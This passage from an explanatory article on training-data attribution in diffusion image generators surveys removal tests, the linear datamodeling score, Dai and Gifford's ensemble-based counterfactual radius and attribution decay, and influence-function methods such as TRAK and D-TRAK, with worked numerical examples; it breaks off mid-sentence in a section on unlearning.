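Seed consistency has limits and depends partly on the model's task. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement between the two main types of network architecture dropped sharply when models filled in missing parts of photographs. Agreement was also only approximate in experiments by Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, where pictures changed even when training images were removed at random.

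Small differences between models can also grow during generation. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues showed two models that started from the same noise, followed similar paths until about halfway, and ended with different faces. Near the point where the paths separate, a training image with a tiny influence on the model could change the whole generated image. A large change at one seed is therefore weak evidence that the removed image contributed much, and a sound test needs many seeds.

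### Removing a batch of images

Researchers can reduce the amount of retraining by removing many images at once. They use an attribution method to rank the training images by estimated influence on a generated picture, remove the top few hundred or thousand, retrain, and compare the result with what they get after removing random images.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues found that removing a well-chosen batch of training images can have a far larger effect than removing a random one. They removed the 500 images that their method ranked highest, 0.42% of the collection, retrained the model, and measured how much worse it predicted noise added to the original picture. They had to remove 57,500 random images, almost half the collection, to get the same effect.

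A single retrained model can also be used to test several pictures. In *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026), researchers chose 2% of the training data for each of 20 generated pictures and removed all the chosen images together, up to 40% of the data. They ran the test with six different random seeds. A picture may change because of images chosen for one of the other 19, so this test, too, needed a comparison with random removals.

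Removing images in batches accounts for some of the redundancy that single removals miss, because near-copies of an image tend to get similar scores and so are removed together. If the picture changes much more than it does after a random removal, the batch as a whole made a difference, but the test doesn't show which images in the batch mattered.

A negative result is harder to interpret. If the ranking includes only two of the three red barn photographs from the earlier example, a model retrained without those two will still generate the barn. The two photographs will look irrelevant, but only because the ranking omitted the third. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues acknowledged that scoring images one at a time can miss such interactions.

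### Training on random subsets

The other way to reduce computation is to train models on random subsets of the collection, often half of it. About half of the models are then trained on any given image and the rest are not, so every model provides some evidence about every image. Georgiev and colleagues drew 100 random halves of each of two collections and trained five models on each half, or 500 models per collection. Researchers can reuse these models to study any generated picture, whereas batch removal usually requires a new model for each picture and each ranking.

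Random subsets can also reveal images that substitute for one another. Suppose each image has an even chance of being in any given subset, and any one of the three barn photographs is enough to produce the barn. When the first photograph is present, the barn always appears. When it is absent, the barn appears three times out of four, because it is missing only if the other two photographs are also absent. Each barn photograph therefore raises the chance of a barn by 1/4, while the irrelevant holiday photograph raises it by 0, whereas single removals gave all four photographs a score of 0.

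This advantage disappears as the number of substitutes grows. With $m$ interchangeable photographs, each one raises the chance of a barn by $(1/2)^{m-1}$, or about 0.2 percentage points for ten photographs. For a style with as many examples as Van Gogh's, training on random halves reveals nothing, because every half still contains far more examples than a model needs to imitate the style.

Researchers mostly use random subsets to check attribution methods. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, which compares a method's predictions with the actual behaviour of models trained on random subsets. Suppose a method gives training image $i$ a score of $\tau_i$ for a certain generated picture. Its prediction for a subset $S_j$ is the sum of the scores of the images in it:

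$$g_j = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i$$

Researchers then train a model on $S_j$ and measure an output $f_j$, such as how well the model reproduces the picture. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predictions and measurements over all $m$ subsets. If there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between subset $j$'s predicted rank and its measured rank. A score of 1 means that the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means that its order was no better than chance.

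Suppose a collection has four images, A, B, C and D, and a method gives them scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0. There are six ways to choose half of the collection. The measurements below are invented, and a higher number means a closer match to the original picture.

| Training images | Predicted output | Measured output | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 5 | 0.70 | 2 | 3 |
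| A, D | 4 | 0.80 | 3 | 2 |
| B, C | 3 | 0.40 | 4 | 5 |
| B, D | 2 | 0.50 | 5 | 4 |
| C, D | 1 | 0.20 | 6 | 6 |

Four subsets are each one place out of order, so the squared differences add up to 4. The score is $1 - 24/210$, or about 0.89. This high score is fair because the method correctly ranks A as the most important, but it also ranks C above D, and the measurements suggest the opposite.

Lin and colleagues checked their Shapley estimates the same way, with contributors in place of single images. Because the measure uses only ranks, multiplying every $\tau_i$ by ten would leave it unchanged, so a high score doesn't mean a method gets the size of an image's effect right. The measure also relies on attribution scores adding up. Three interchangeable barn photographs break this assumption, because the prediction rises with each photograph added, but the barn appears with the first and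 the other two don't change it. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues preferred batch removal partly for this reason.

Researchers often use the model's error in predicting noise as the measured output because this takes less compute than generating pictures. Liu and colleagues cautioned that this error can change even when the picture doesn't.

### Two models with no training images in common

Kadkhodaie and colleagues went much further than removing a batch of images. They divided CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into two sets with no images in common, trained a diffusion model on each, and generated faces with both models from the same starting noise. The photographs were 80×80 pixels. To keep the same picture from appearing in both sets, the researchers first filtered out near-duplicates, defined as images with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

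The researchers repeated the experiment with sets of different sizes, from one image to 100,000. With up to 100 images, each model reproduced photographs from its own set, so the two models' pictures had little in common. With 1,000, the models produced distorted versions of training photographs. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled the closest photographs in either set. Measured by cosine similarity, the two models' pictures became more similar to each other and less similar to the training images as the sets grew. The researchers found the same pattern with photographs of bedrooms and with a second network architecture.

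Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan confirmed the result on further collections, including faces, animals and churches, with up to 30,000 images in each set. They also offered an explanation. Much of the agreement comes from two simple statistics that any large random sample of the same collection will share: the average image, and the way pixels vary together. A model that learned only these would turn starting noise $z$ into approximately

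$$x \approx \hat{\mu} + \hat{\Sigma}^{1/2} z,$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the average training image and $\hat{\Sigma}$ is the table of how pixels vary together, called the covariance. Real diffusion models learn a good deal more, but their pictures often resembled those from this formula.

The formula also shows how an image can contribute to every picture without making a noticeable difference to any. Removing image $x_i$ from a collection of $n$ changes the average by

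$$\frac{\hat{\mu} - x_i}{n-1}.$$

With 30,000 images, removing one moves the average by about one thirty-thousandth of its distance from that image. Every training image affects the average, and therefore every picture, but each one's effect shrinks as the collection grows.

Other findings limit how far the result extends. When Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan divided a collection so that the two sets had different averages or different variation, the models agreed much less. The models also needed more data to agree on fine detail than on overall layout. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared the directions in which two models, again with no training images in common, changed the same slightly noisy pictures. Even with 10,000 or more training images, the cosine similarity between those directions fell as low as 0.55 to 0.60. The last steps of generation, which settle fine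 texture, work on pictures with this little noise.

These experiments also used small images, mostly of one kind of subject at a time, and no text prompts. A commercial model trains on a far more varied collection with many near-copies, so its behaviour could differ in either direction.

### What this implies for the two meanings

The experiment suggests that removing even half of a collection can make almost no difference to an image. If a model trained on both sets of celebrity photographs drew the same face as the two models trained on one set each, each set would have a but-for effect close to zero, although removing both would leave the model with no faces to learn from. The red barn example works the same way, but with one photograph removed instead of 100,000.

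The experiment shows that feature attribution can't rely on resemblance alone. Suppose someone searches the first model's training set for the photograph most similar to a generated face. The second model drew almost the same face without training on that photograph, so the resemblance doesn't show that the photograph was the source. It could still have been the source, because the first model may have learned the shape of an eye from certain photographs and the second model from others.

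A model can also learn features of images it was never trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained a diffusion model entirely on pictures that another diffusion model had generated. From the same starting noise, the two models produced closely matching pictures 80% of the time. The second model's training set contained none of the first model's training images, so there were none to remove, yet what the first model had learned from them still shaped the second model's pictures. Someone testing whether an artist's work influenced a model would therefore have to consider generated imitations in the training data as well as the artist's own files.

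These results don't show that a model could still reproduce an artist's style if all the artist's work were removed, because a random division leaves plenty of examples of any common style in both sets. Testing this would require putting all of an artist's work in one set and none in the other. Models trained on deliberately mismatched sets disagreed, which suggests that such a division could matter. But those sets differed in their overall statistics, and one artist's paintings would hardly change the average of a collection of millions.

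## Switching off the parts of a model that saw an image

Dai and Gifford found a way to test removals without retraining the model each time. Their study, *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, appeared in *Nature Communications* on August 18, 2026. They built what they call a diffusion ensemble rather than one large network. Gordon described it as many smaller components that each train on a different slice of the data. To see what the model would have made without a particular training image, they switch off the components that trained on it and generate the picture again with the rest.

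### How the ensemble works

A small invented example shows the idea. Suppose a collection has four images, A to D, and a generator has six components. Each image goes to three of them:

| Component | Training images |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | A, C |
| 3 | A, D |
| 4 | B, C |
| 5 | B, D |
| 6 | C, D |

Each component is a small diffusion model that takes a noisy picture and predicts the noise. The ensemble then has to combine the six predictions. Maier (2026), in *When the AI Echoes No Single Voice*, reported that Dai and Gifford's ensembles take a plain average of their components' outputs, which in this example gives

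$$\epsilon_{\text{full}} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \epsilon_3 + \epsilon_4 + \epsilon_5 + \epsilon_6\right).$$

To remove image A, the program switches off components 1, 2 and 3 and averages the others:

$$\epsilon_{\text{without A}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\epsilon_4 + \epsilon_5 + \epsilon_6\right).$$

Images B, C and D were each used to train two of the three components still switched on. The reduced ensemble starts from the same seed as the full one, and the difference between their pictures is the measured effect of A. The components train separately, so A could not have affected the parameters of components 4, 5 and 6. Gifford told Gordon that all earlier methods were approximate and that this was the first exact way to delete training data efficiently at large scale.

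The method saves work mostly by reusing the same components. There are only 20 ways to choose three components out of six, so 20 extra pictures would cover every removal, however large the collection. But with 162,770 images, about 8,000 would share each combination, and the program could only remove them together. Using 20 components and assigning each image to ten of them would allow 184,756 combinations, enough for every image to have its own.

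The method is exact in the sense that none of the remaining components were trained on the image, but it does not reproduce the result of retraining the whole ensemble without it. If A had never been in the collection, components 1, 2 and 3 would still have been trained on B, C and D, and all six components would be running. Switching off three of them changes the generated image partly because A is gone and partly because half the ensemble is gone. Losing half the ensemble will usually make A look more important than it was, so a small change is better evidence that A mattered little than a large change is that A mattered a lot.

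Researchers also have to choose the unit of removal, such as a single image or an artist, before training. Suppose each of an artist's ten paintings went to a random three of the six components. The chance that a particular component saw none of them would be 1 in 1,024, so switching off every component that saw one would almost certainly leave none to generate with. To test the removal of an artist, researchers have to send all of the artist's images to the same components.

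Removing several images at once causes a similar difficulty. In the example, removing A and B leaves only component 6, and removing A, B and C leaves none. If each image goes to a random half of the components, each removal halves the number left, so an ensemble of 1,000 would have about one component left after ten removals. The method is therefore much better suited to testing one unit at a time than to searching for groups of images that can replace one another.

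### The counterfactual radius

Dai and Gifford wanted to know whether any training item at all had made a difference to a picture. For each generated picture, they imagined every alternative version that would result from removing one unit of training data, and called this collection the picture's counterfactual universe. The counterfactual radius is the distance from the original to the alternative that differs from it most:

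$$R(\epsilon, c) = \max_{u}\; d\big(G_D(\epsilon, c),\; G_{D \setminus u}(\epsilon, c)\big)$$

Here $u$ runs over all the units, which may be single images, people or artists. The rest of the notation is the same as in the but-for formula. The radius is large if at least one single removal would have changed the picture a lot, and small otherwise.

MIT's announcement illustrated a small radius with a painted portrait of a man, generated by a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists. The announcement showed it beside more than 200 of the portraits the model would have made if one artist's works had been left out of its training data, and they all looked extremely similar.

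Because the radius is a maximum, it is likely to be larger when there are more images to remove. If removals changed pictures only by random amounts, the largest of 160,000 changes would normally exceed the largest of 256. If the radius shrinks as the collection grows, it does so despite this effect.

### How the radius changed with more data

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. These included CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of animals and vehicles), CelebA (photographs of celebrities), and two art collections, MetFaces and ArtBench. According to Kaptur, six of the ensembles allowed the removal of all images of one person and two allowed the removal of all images by one artist, which leaves 16 for single images.

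The radius shrank with the size of the training set for all three units, whether the researchers measured distance in pixels or with embeddings from OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. Maier reported that, for single images, a difference as large as the one between the smallest and largest training sets would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

The decline followed an inverse power law. If $N$ is the size of the training set, the average radius is approximately

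$$R \approx a\,N^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Each doubling of the data multiplies the radius by the same factor, $2^{-b}$. If $b$ were 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much data would make the radius ten times smaller.

A quantity that follows this law keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Gordon wrote that for models with large training sets, the connection between a picture and its sources "has disappeared". The law supports this only if changes below some threshold count as no change. The caption to the 744-artist picture, which also appears in Gordon's article, is more exact. It says the output often "won't change appreciably".

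Kaptur described two of the pictures. One came from a model trained on 1,336 artworks. The training image most like it was a painting from the 1400s that may be by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. The picture changed a great deal when the researchers removed all of Campin's work. The other came from a model trained on 50,000 artworks. That picture stayed essentially the same when they removed everything by Thomas Jones, an eighteenth-century Welsh landscape painter.

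These examples show a large and a small effect, but they differ in the kind of picture as well as the amount of data. The two models probably learned from MetFaces, which has 1,336 images of faces cropped from works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and ArtBench, which has a training set of 50,000 artworks in ten styles. The evidence for attribution decay comes from the trend across all the ensembles.

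### Ruling out other explanations

The ensembles might have caused the decay, so Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 separate diffusion models from scratch on small subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It would take that many runs to remove each image in turn from one set of 256 and another of 1,024, and to train a model on each full set. The radius shrank in these models too. Kaptur added that the test confirmed that switching off components gives the same answer as retraining.

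The decay persisted when the researchers held the removed fraction constant, so the same share of images has less influence in a large collection than in a small one. This means the decay doesn't occur only because one image makes up a smaller share of a larger collection (0.4% of 256 images but 0.0006% of 162,770).

The amount of training could also differ between small and large collections, so Dai and Gifford repeated the experiment with a fixed number of epochs, or complete passes through the data. They also tested models that respond to text prompts and models that generate a requested class of object. They compared pictures using four measures of similarity. Gordon reported that the decay appeared in every case.

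### How often the closest match is wrong

Dai and Gifford used their removals to test the method many people would use to find the source of a generated picture, which is to look for the training image that most resembles it. According to Kaptur, the false attribution rate, meaning how often the closest match was not the actual cause of the picture, rose toward 1.0 as the training sets grew. In models trained on tens of thousands of images, the closest match was almost never the cause.

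The search can fail by choosing the wrong image when another image made the difference, or by choosing an image when no single image did. Attribution decay makes the second kind of failure more common. If no removal changes the picture, even a perfect method would be wrong if it had to choose an image. A false attribution rate near 1.0 therefore doesn't mean that the search has become worse at recognising sources.

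If the search returns one of the three interchangeable red barn photographs, the barn still appears in the generated image after that photograph is removed, so the result counts as a false attribution. Yet the photograph may be one of those the model learned to draw the barn from. The false-attribution rate is strong evidence against using resemblance to prove but-for attribution, but it doesn't show that the closest image supplied no visual features.

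### Redundancy as an explanation

According to Kaptur, Dai and Gifford conjectured that attribution decays because the features that drive a model's behaviour appear redundantly across the training set, so removing any one unit leaves enough of them elsewhere. Individual images would then be essential only when data is sparse. If they are right, removal tests of large models run into overdetermination, where a picture depends on its training images collectively but would survive the removal of any one of them.

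The researchers pointed out that, if the conjecture is right, removing duplicates from a training set might make a model's pictures easier to attribute. Developers often remove duplicates already, because this makes a model less likely to memorise and reproduce particular images. Suppose a collection contains three copies of one barn photograph, and any copy is enough for the model to draw the barn. Removing one copy then has no effect. After deduplication, the model still draws the barn from the one remaining copy, but removing that copy makes the barn disappear, so a removal test can identify its source.

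The counterfactual radius therefore depends on the rest of the collection as well as on what the model learned from a particular image. A photographer whose picture is widely copied online could be harder to identify as a source than one whose picture exists in a single copy, even if the model learned more from the first photographer.

Testing the conjecture would require training sets of the same size with different amounts of duplication. Only deleting duplicates would also shrink the training set, and a smaller set should have a larger radius anyway. Researchers would have to replace the deleted copies with new images and check whether the radius still grew.

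Training images are probably redundant even without near-copies. Kadkhodaie and colleagues filtered near-duplicates out of CelebA before dividing it into two sets, and the models trained on each set still drew nearly identical faces. The sets shared broad patterns of how faces look, which removing near-duplicates doesn't eliminate. Deduplication may therefore raise attributability mainly for pictures that depend on a particular work, and do little for a generic face.

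Melcher, who wrote the Kaptur article, reasoned that because redundancy is a property of datasets, attribution decay may not be specific to image models. Gordon said that whether it occurs in large language models is an open question.

### Ensembles and ordinary generators

No commercial image generator is known to work like Dai and Gifford's ensembles, and the design could itself weaken the influence of individual images. If half the components trained on a painting, the ensemble averages their predictions with those of components that never saw it. This averaging, which a single network doesn't do, might remove an unusual detail that one component learned.

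Dai and Gifford compared the ensembles with 24 conventional diffusion models trained on the same data, and the pictures were about equally good by standard measures. The ensembles work as generators, but they may still depend on single images to a different degree than conventional models do. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), an independent study of diffusion ensembles, found that combining models generally improved their predictions during noise removal and the probability they assigned to real images. It did not consistently improve FID, a common measure of how realistic and varied generated pictures are. Two systems can therefore produce pictures of similar quality while modeling the data differently.

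Dai told Gordon that the ensembles also do "very poorly" with little data but improve faster than a conventional model as data increases. Some of the large radii for small collections could therefore reflect poor generators as well as the size of the collections.

The 1,282 MNIST models are better evidence, because each was a separate model trained in the ordinary way. They make it unlikely that attribution decay is only a product of the ensemble design. But handwritten digits are far simpler than paintings or photographs, and the training sets were small. No one has yet measured the radius in an ordinary generator trained on a hundred thousand paintings.

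An existing commercial generator doesn't come with components that its developer can switch off, so the developer can't simply apply the exact test to it. Gifford said that companies "need to revise their models" if they want to show that their outputs don't derive from individual people or items.

### From 160,000 images to a billion

Kaptur put the training sets of production models at around a billion images, about 6,000 times the size of the largest set in the study. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* reported that Dai and Gifford expect commercial models to be far less attributable than theirs because of this difference in size.

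The trend somewhat supports that expectation, since it held while the training sets grew more than 600-fold. But the projected effect depends heavily on the exponent $b$. If the same law continued to a billion images, the radius would shrink by a further factor of about 78 with $b = 0.5$, but only 2.4 with $b = 0.1$. The law also might not hold for training sets so much larger than those tested.

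A commercial collection also has a different mix of subjects. The largest test's figure of 162,770 is the size of CelebA's standard training set, so that test probably used only celebrity faces. Almost any face in such a collection has many others like it. A billion images from the web include some subjects with millions of pictures and others with only one or two. If a village church appears in two photographs, a generated picture of that church may depend on both, however many images of other subjects the collection contains.

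A larger dataset may include more photographs of the church, which would make each one easier to replace, but it will also include new subjects that appear only once. The average radius could keep falling while some generated pictures still depend on a single training image, and those are the pictures for which a removal test would find a source.

### Removing the files and removing the work

Dai and Gifford's method guarantees that the remaining components were never trained on certain files, but not that they were never exposed to the work in those files. In the Hockney example, components trained on none of the painter's own images could still have learned the splash from parodies and other images based on it.

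Some coverage used the *Mona Lisa* as an example of a picture that a model could reproduce without having trained on it. Melcher raised the same objection here, writing that the example isn't in the study and is impossible if taken literally, because a model can't render a specific painting it has no information about.

This objection weakens results for some artists more than for others. Thomas Jones is much less famous than Leonardo, and a curated collection of artworks is unlikely to contain many hidden copies of Jones's paintings. If a generated picture stays the same without the components that saw his paintings, other painters' landscapes are the more likely explanation. For a famous painting in a collection from the web, copies are an equally plausible explanation. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could use a copy-detection network to find the copies and assign them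 all to the same components as the original.

The same distinction applies to reports about style. According to MIT News, The Register's Thomas Claburn wrote that large models can still reproduce an artist's style after the artist's work is removed. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gave Picasso as an example. The artist removals that Kaptur described tested whether particular pictures changed. To show that a model had kept Picasso's style, researchers would need to remove his work and then ask the model for many pictures in that style. If it could still produce them, researchers would have to find out whether it had learned the style from copies and imitations of Picasso or from unrelated art.

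### "Often" and "impossible"

The study's title and the headline of MIT's announcement both include the word "often", but much of the press coverage left it out. Gizmodo's headline ended with "A New Study Says That's Impossible", and the article called the models' outputs "completely" unattributable. Semafor's headline also dropped the qualification, although the article's first sentence referred to "most" images from models with large training sets. Europa Press' *Un hallazgo del MIT revela que ninguna obra o autor influye* (2026) stated in its headline that no work or author on its own influences a generated image, without mentioning the size of the training set.

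Other reports kept closer to the finding. Loupia (2026), in *Pourquoi il devient presque impossible de retrouver l'origine d'une image générée*, called tracing a generated image's origin "almost impossible" beyond a certain volume of training data. RightsTech's *Does generative AI actually copy artists?* (2026) described attribution as getting harder as a model trains on more data. Digital Trends, as quoted by MIT News, called the connection "increasingly difficult to trace".

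Some of the stronger versions come from the researchers' own language. Gizmodo quoted a passage from the study that describes attribution to images, people and artists as "infeasible" when the training set is large. In an extract published by MIT News, Computerworld attributed the phrase "practically impossible" to the researchers. Dai told Yavuz that with large datasets, removing any one piece of data does not significantly alter the image.

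These phrases blur two claims. "Difficult to trace" suggests that a source exists but investigators can't find it. Dai and Gifford claim that, for many pictures, no single source made an appreciable difference, so better tools wouldn't find one. Fast Company's Jesus Diaz, whom MIT News quoted, came closer to the first claim when he described a picture that resembles an artist's work but has "no provable causal link" to that artist's contribution.

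Both claims allow that the picture depends on the training data as a whole. Dai pointed out to Yavuz that a model couldn't exist if its developers removed every artwork from the dataset. He argued to Gordon that if removing any single piece of data changes nothing, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece. His argument leaves open whether a group of pieces was responsible.

Memorised images are the clearest exception to attribution decay. An earlier study described in The Decoder found that diffusion models copy less as their training sets grow, which fits attribution decay, but that models such as Stable Diffusion, which trained on about two billion images, still sometimes "blatantly copy". Kaptur reports that Dai and Gifford acknowledged that production models still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs.

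At that rate, a service that generates ten million pictures a day would produce about ten near-copies daily. The rate for a particular user could be much higher, because some prompts make a model reproduce a training image, as Gizmodo reported in an earlier article about memorisation. An average over ordinary outputs is a poor guide to how likely someone is to succeed in deliberately extracting a particular picture.

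If the training set contains many copies of a photograph, though, a removal test would have to remove all of them at once to trace a generated near-copy to its source.

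## Estimating the effect of removal without retraining

Retraining a model without each image in turn takes too much computation, so researchers usually start from the finished model and estimate how it would have differed if it had been trained without certain images. Some methods estimate the effect of removing one image, and others the effect of removing a whole artistic style. The methods' accuracy varies a lot between models.

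### Influence functions

Most of these methods derive from influence functions, which statisticians developed to measure how much a result depends on any one data point. Removing one image from a large collection should change the model's parameters only slightly, so researchers can use calculus to estimate the change.

Write $L(x_i, \theta)$ for the training loss on image $x_i$, and suppose that training found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over all $N$ images. The estimate then takes four steps:

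1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the training image, $g_i = \nabla_\theta L(x_i, \theta^*)$. This is a list with one number per parameter, which gives how fast the loss on that image would rise if the parameter rose slightly.
2. Compute the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and so how firmly the collection as a whole holds the parameters in place.
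3. Estimate where the parameters would settle without the image. At the minimum, the pulls of all the images balance. Without $x_i$ they balance at a slightly different point, $\theta_{-i} \approx \theta^* + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} g_i$.
4. Choose a number $f$ that describes the output, such as the loss on the generated picture, and compute its gradient, $g_f = \nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)$. This converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the output.

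Together, these steps give

$$f(\theta_{-i}) - f(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, g_f^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

If $f$ is the loss on the generated picture, a positive result means that removing $x_i$ would raise that loss, so $x_i$ helped the model produce the picture.

A model with a single parameter illustrates the formula. Suppose the data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on each number $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The best parameter is the average, 5. The gradient on the last number is $5 - 9 = -4$ and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 9 will lower the parameter by 4/3. The average of 2 and 4 is 3, so the parameter actually falls by 2. The estimate is poor because the removed number is a third of the data. With 30,000 numbers, the estimate would be wrong by about one part in 30,000.

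Large neural networks violate most of the assumptions behind this derivation. Developers usually stop training after a set number of passes through the data, when the pulls of the images may not balance. The derivation also assumes a convex loss, which has a single valley, but a network's loss has many, and retraining may end in a different one. Inverting the Hessian is also difficult. For a small diffusion model with 35.7 million parameters, the Hessian would have about 1.3 quadrillion entries. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier researchers had found its inverse numerically unstable in deep networks.

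The estimated effect of removing a group of images is also just the sum of their individual influence scores. Even if each score were perfectly accurate, the sum would miss the joint effect of removing the three interchangeable barn photographs, and better approximations of the Hessian can't fix this.

### TRAK, and a result that the theory did not predict

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues developed in 2023 for image classifiers, makes the calculation affordable. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$, which shrinks it to a much shorter list while roughly preserving how gradients compare with one another. Zheng and colleagues shortened theirs from 35.7 million numbers to 32,768. TRAK then replaces the Hessian with a table built from the shortened gradients of all the training images. Applied to a diffusion model, the score of training image $x_i$ for generated picture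 $\hat{x}$ is

$$\tau_i = \phi(\hat{x})^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(x_i), \qquad \phi(x) = P^\top \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the training images' shortened gradients. The score is high when the two images pull the parameters in similar directions. The inverse in the middle discounts directions in which much of the collection pulls, since those say little about any one image.

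That discount improved attribution considerably in a test by Zheng and colleagues, who trained a model on 5,000 tiny photographs of cars and horses. They compared methods by the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the behaviour of models trained on random subsets of the data. For generated pictures, comparing gradients directly scored 0.04, while TRAK scored 0.16.

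They then found by luck that taking the gradient of a different quantity worked better. The training loss measures the distance between the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$ and the true noise $\epsilon$. Their variant, D-TRAK, leaves out the true noise and takes the gradient of $\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2$, the squared length of the prediction. TRAK's derivation doesn't justify this change, since the quantity to predict was still the training loss, but the score rose from 0.16 to 0.26. On a model fine-tuned on paintings in two styles, it rose from 0.20 to 0.27.

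To see where the improvement came from, Zheng and colleagues tried a range of gradients between two extremes:

$$\big(\eta\,\epsilon_\theta - (1-\eta)\,\epsilon\big)^\top \nabla_\theta \epsilon_\theta.$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives D-TRAK, which uses only the prediction, while $\eta = 0$ uses only the true noise. The midpoint, $\eta = 0.5$, gives the gradient of the actual training loss. Of the values tested, it scored worst, and scores rose as $\eta$ moved away from it in either direction.

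If TRAK's assumptions held for diffusion models, the midpoint should have done best. Zheng and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for why it didn't, and concluded that, for networks like these, following the theory can make attribution worse. A theoretical derivation is therefore little reason to trust an attribution score. The evidence has to come from comparisons with retrained models, and those comparisons exist only for models small enough to retrain.

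### The Diffusion Attribution Score

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) offered a possible explanation in *Diffusion Attribution Score*. They argued against comparing training losses, because the loss measures how far each model's prediction is from the true noise, not how much the two models' predictions differ. Suppose the true noise at some pixel is 5, the full model predicts 4 and the counterfactual model predicts 6. Both are off by 1, so the loss is the same, although the predictions differ by 2. In their example, a model trained on cats and dogs draws a cat. A model trained without the cats draws a dog from the same seed, but the loss may be about the same.

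Their score therefore estimates the difference between the two models' predictions directly:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_{-i}}(x_t, t)\|^2\,\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the generated picture with noise added and $\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters without image $i$. To avoid retraining, they estimate $\theta_{-i}$ with one step of Newton's method, which is close to step 3 of the influence function. A small experiment supported the choice. They removed 1,000 random images, retrained, and regenerated 60 pictures. The amount by which each picture changed had a correlation of 0.49 with the change in predicted noise, but only 0.26 with the change in loss.

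On this account, D-TRAK works because it drops the true noise, but it loses information by reducing each prediction to its length. The account explains one end of the range that Zheng and colleagues tested, but it doesn't obviously explain why scores also rose at the other end, where the gradient kept the true noise and dropped the prediction.

Lin, Tao and colleagues also ran a removal test on two models, each trained or fine-tuned on 5,000 images. For 60 generated pictures, they removed the 1,000 training images that each attribution method ranked highest, retrained, and regenerated the pictures from the same seeds. The figures for TRAK and D-TRAK match those Zheng and colleagues had published.

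| Method | Cars and horses: pixel distance | Cars and horses: CLIP similarity | Paintings: distance | Paintings: CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 5.90 | 0.94 | 168.37 | 0.84 |
| D-TRAK | 8.97 | 0.88 | 187.61 | 0.77 |
| Diffusion Attribution Score | 10.58 | 0.83 | 203.76 | 0.71 |

A greater distance or a lower similarity means the picture changed more. (Lin, Tao and colleagues assign the CLIP figures to the opposite collections in their text, but the order here follows Zheng and colleagues' paper.) The distances for paintings are measured between compressed encodings of the pictures instead of pixels, so they are not on the same scale as those for cars and horses.

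Of the methods tested, the Diffusion Attribution Score found the most influential sets of 1,000 images on both models. Each set was a fifth of its collection, so the test can't show whether the first image in the ranking mattered more than the five-hundredth. For the paintings, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and removed images only from the fine-tuning set, so the model kept whatever it had already learned about painting from its original training data.

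On the linear datamodeling score, the method reached 0.31 for generated cars and horses and 0.32 for the paintings in two styles. These are the highest scores in the comparison but still modest correlations. The score the method gives each training image is a squared distance, so it can't be negative and doesn't distinguish an image that made the model more likely to produce a picture from one that made it less likely. This isn't a problem for the but-for question, since removing either image would change the picture, but it would be a problem if the scores were used to pay artists.

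### Attributing one step of generation

The methods so far attribute a finished picture. Georgiev and colleagues attributed single steps of its generation instead. In the early steps, when the picture is still mostly noise, the model could go on to draw many different things, and the images that influence it then may differ from those that influence the last touches. Their method, Journey TRAK, takes the half-finished picture $x_t$ at step $t$ and puts it in place of the finished one:

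$$\tau_{i,t} = \phi_t(x_t)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(x_i),$$

where $\phi_t$ is the shortened gradient of the loss at that step alone. The result estimates how removing one training image would change what the model does at that point. A picture therefore gets many rankings. One image may score highly while the layout is forming and have no influence on the texture.

Other researchers have tested the method mainly on finished pictures, which is not its purpose. When Lin, Tao and colleagues averaged its scores over all the steps, it reached 0.12 for cars and horses, below TRAK's 0.16. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues used only step 400 of 1,000 and removed the 1,000 images the method ranked highest. The generated pictures changed more in pixels than with TRAK (0.054 against 0.047), but the loss on the original pictures rose less. The researchers suspected that one step was not enough to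 find images that influence the loss at every level of noise.

### Unlearning the generated picture

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on some item. To attribute a generated image without retraining, one can unlearn a training image and check whether the model can still produce the generated one. Testing every image in a collection of 118,287 photographs this way takes 118,287 rounds of unlearning. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues instead unlearn the generated image, as though it had been in the training set, and check which training images the model now handles worse. This takes one round of unlearning per generated image.

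Each update raises the loss on the generated picture $\hat{x}$:

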